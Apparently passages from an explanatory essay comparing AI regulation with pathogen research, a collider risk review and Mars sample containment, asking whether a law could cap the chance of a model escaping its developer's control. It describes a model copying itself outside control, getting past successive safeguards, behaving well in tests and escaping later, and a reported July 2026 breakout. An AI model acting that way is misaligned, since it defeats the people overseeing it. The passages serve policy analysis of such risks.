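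Pathogen research also resembles AI in that its dangerous and useful work overlap. A scientist may alter a virus to design a vaccine, and a developer may make a model better at biology to find drugs. But the commercial stakes are much smaller in pathogen research, and the American government could stop many of the experiments by refusing to fund them. It doesn't fund frontier training runs, so an AI ban would need a statute, and Congress hasn't passed such a ban even for pathogen research.

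The collider was one machine in one place, run by a laboratory that had no product to sell and no rival about to start the same experiment, so a single decision could settle the matter. The case most resembles AI in who assessed the risk, since AI developers also employ many of the people best able to judge their systems. Johnson's questions about mistakes and incentives would suit an AI safety case well. His question about changing theories would be hard for any developer to answer, because nobody has a settled theory of how AI systems behave.

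Mars missions have few actors and little commercial pressure, and the rocks will still be there if the agencies wait 20 years.

### Could an AI law limit a measurable step?

The Mars approach is attractive for AI because regulators would not have to estimate the probability of the catastrophe itself. A law could limit the chance that a model copies itself outside its developer's control. If the limit were one in 100,000 per model, the chance of a catastrophe that begins with such an escape would be no higher than that, even if nobody could say what an escaped model would do.

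To support that figure by testing alone, a developer would need about 300,000 realistic escape attempts, all of them unsuccessful. This is hard but not absurd, since the developer can have a model make the attempts in a simulated environment and see whether they succeed.

Unlike a Martian microbe, an AI model might look for weaknesses in its containment. Engineers can treat two seals as independent if nothing is trying to open both, but a capable model that gets past one safeguard could use what it learned to get past the next. It could also behave well in tests and try to escape later. Judging by the July 2026 breakout, OpenAI's containment was far below the standard for Mars rocks.

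The limit would also cover only catastrophes that begin with an escape. Scientists can learn nearly everything they want from a Martian rock inside a sealed laboratory, while AI companies earn money by giving millions of people access to their models. A customer could use a model to make a pathogen without the model leaving the company's servers. A legislature could set limits on other steps, such as the chance that a criminal gets past a model's safeguards against helping with weapons. But it would have to find a measurable step on every important route to a catastrophe, and nobody has a complete list of the routes that involve loss of control.
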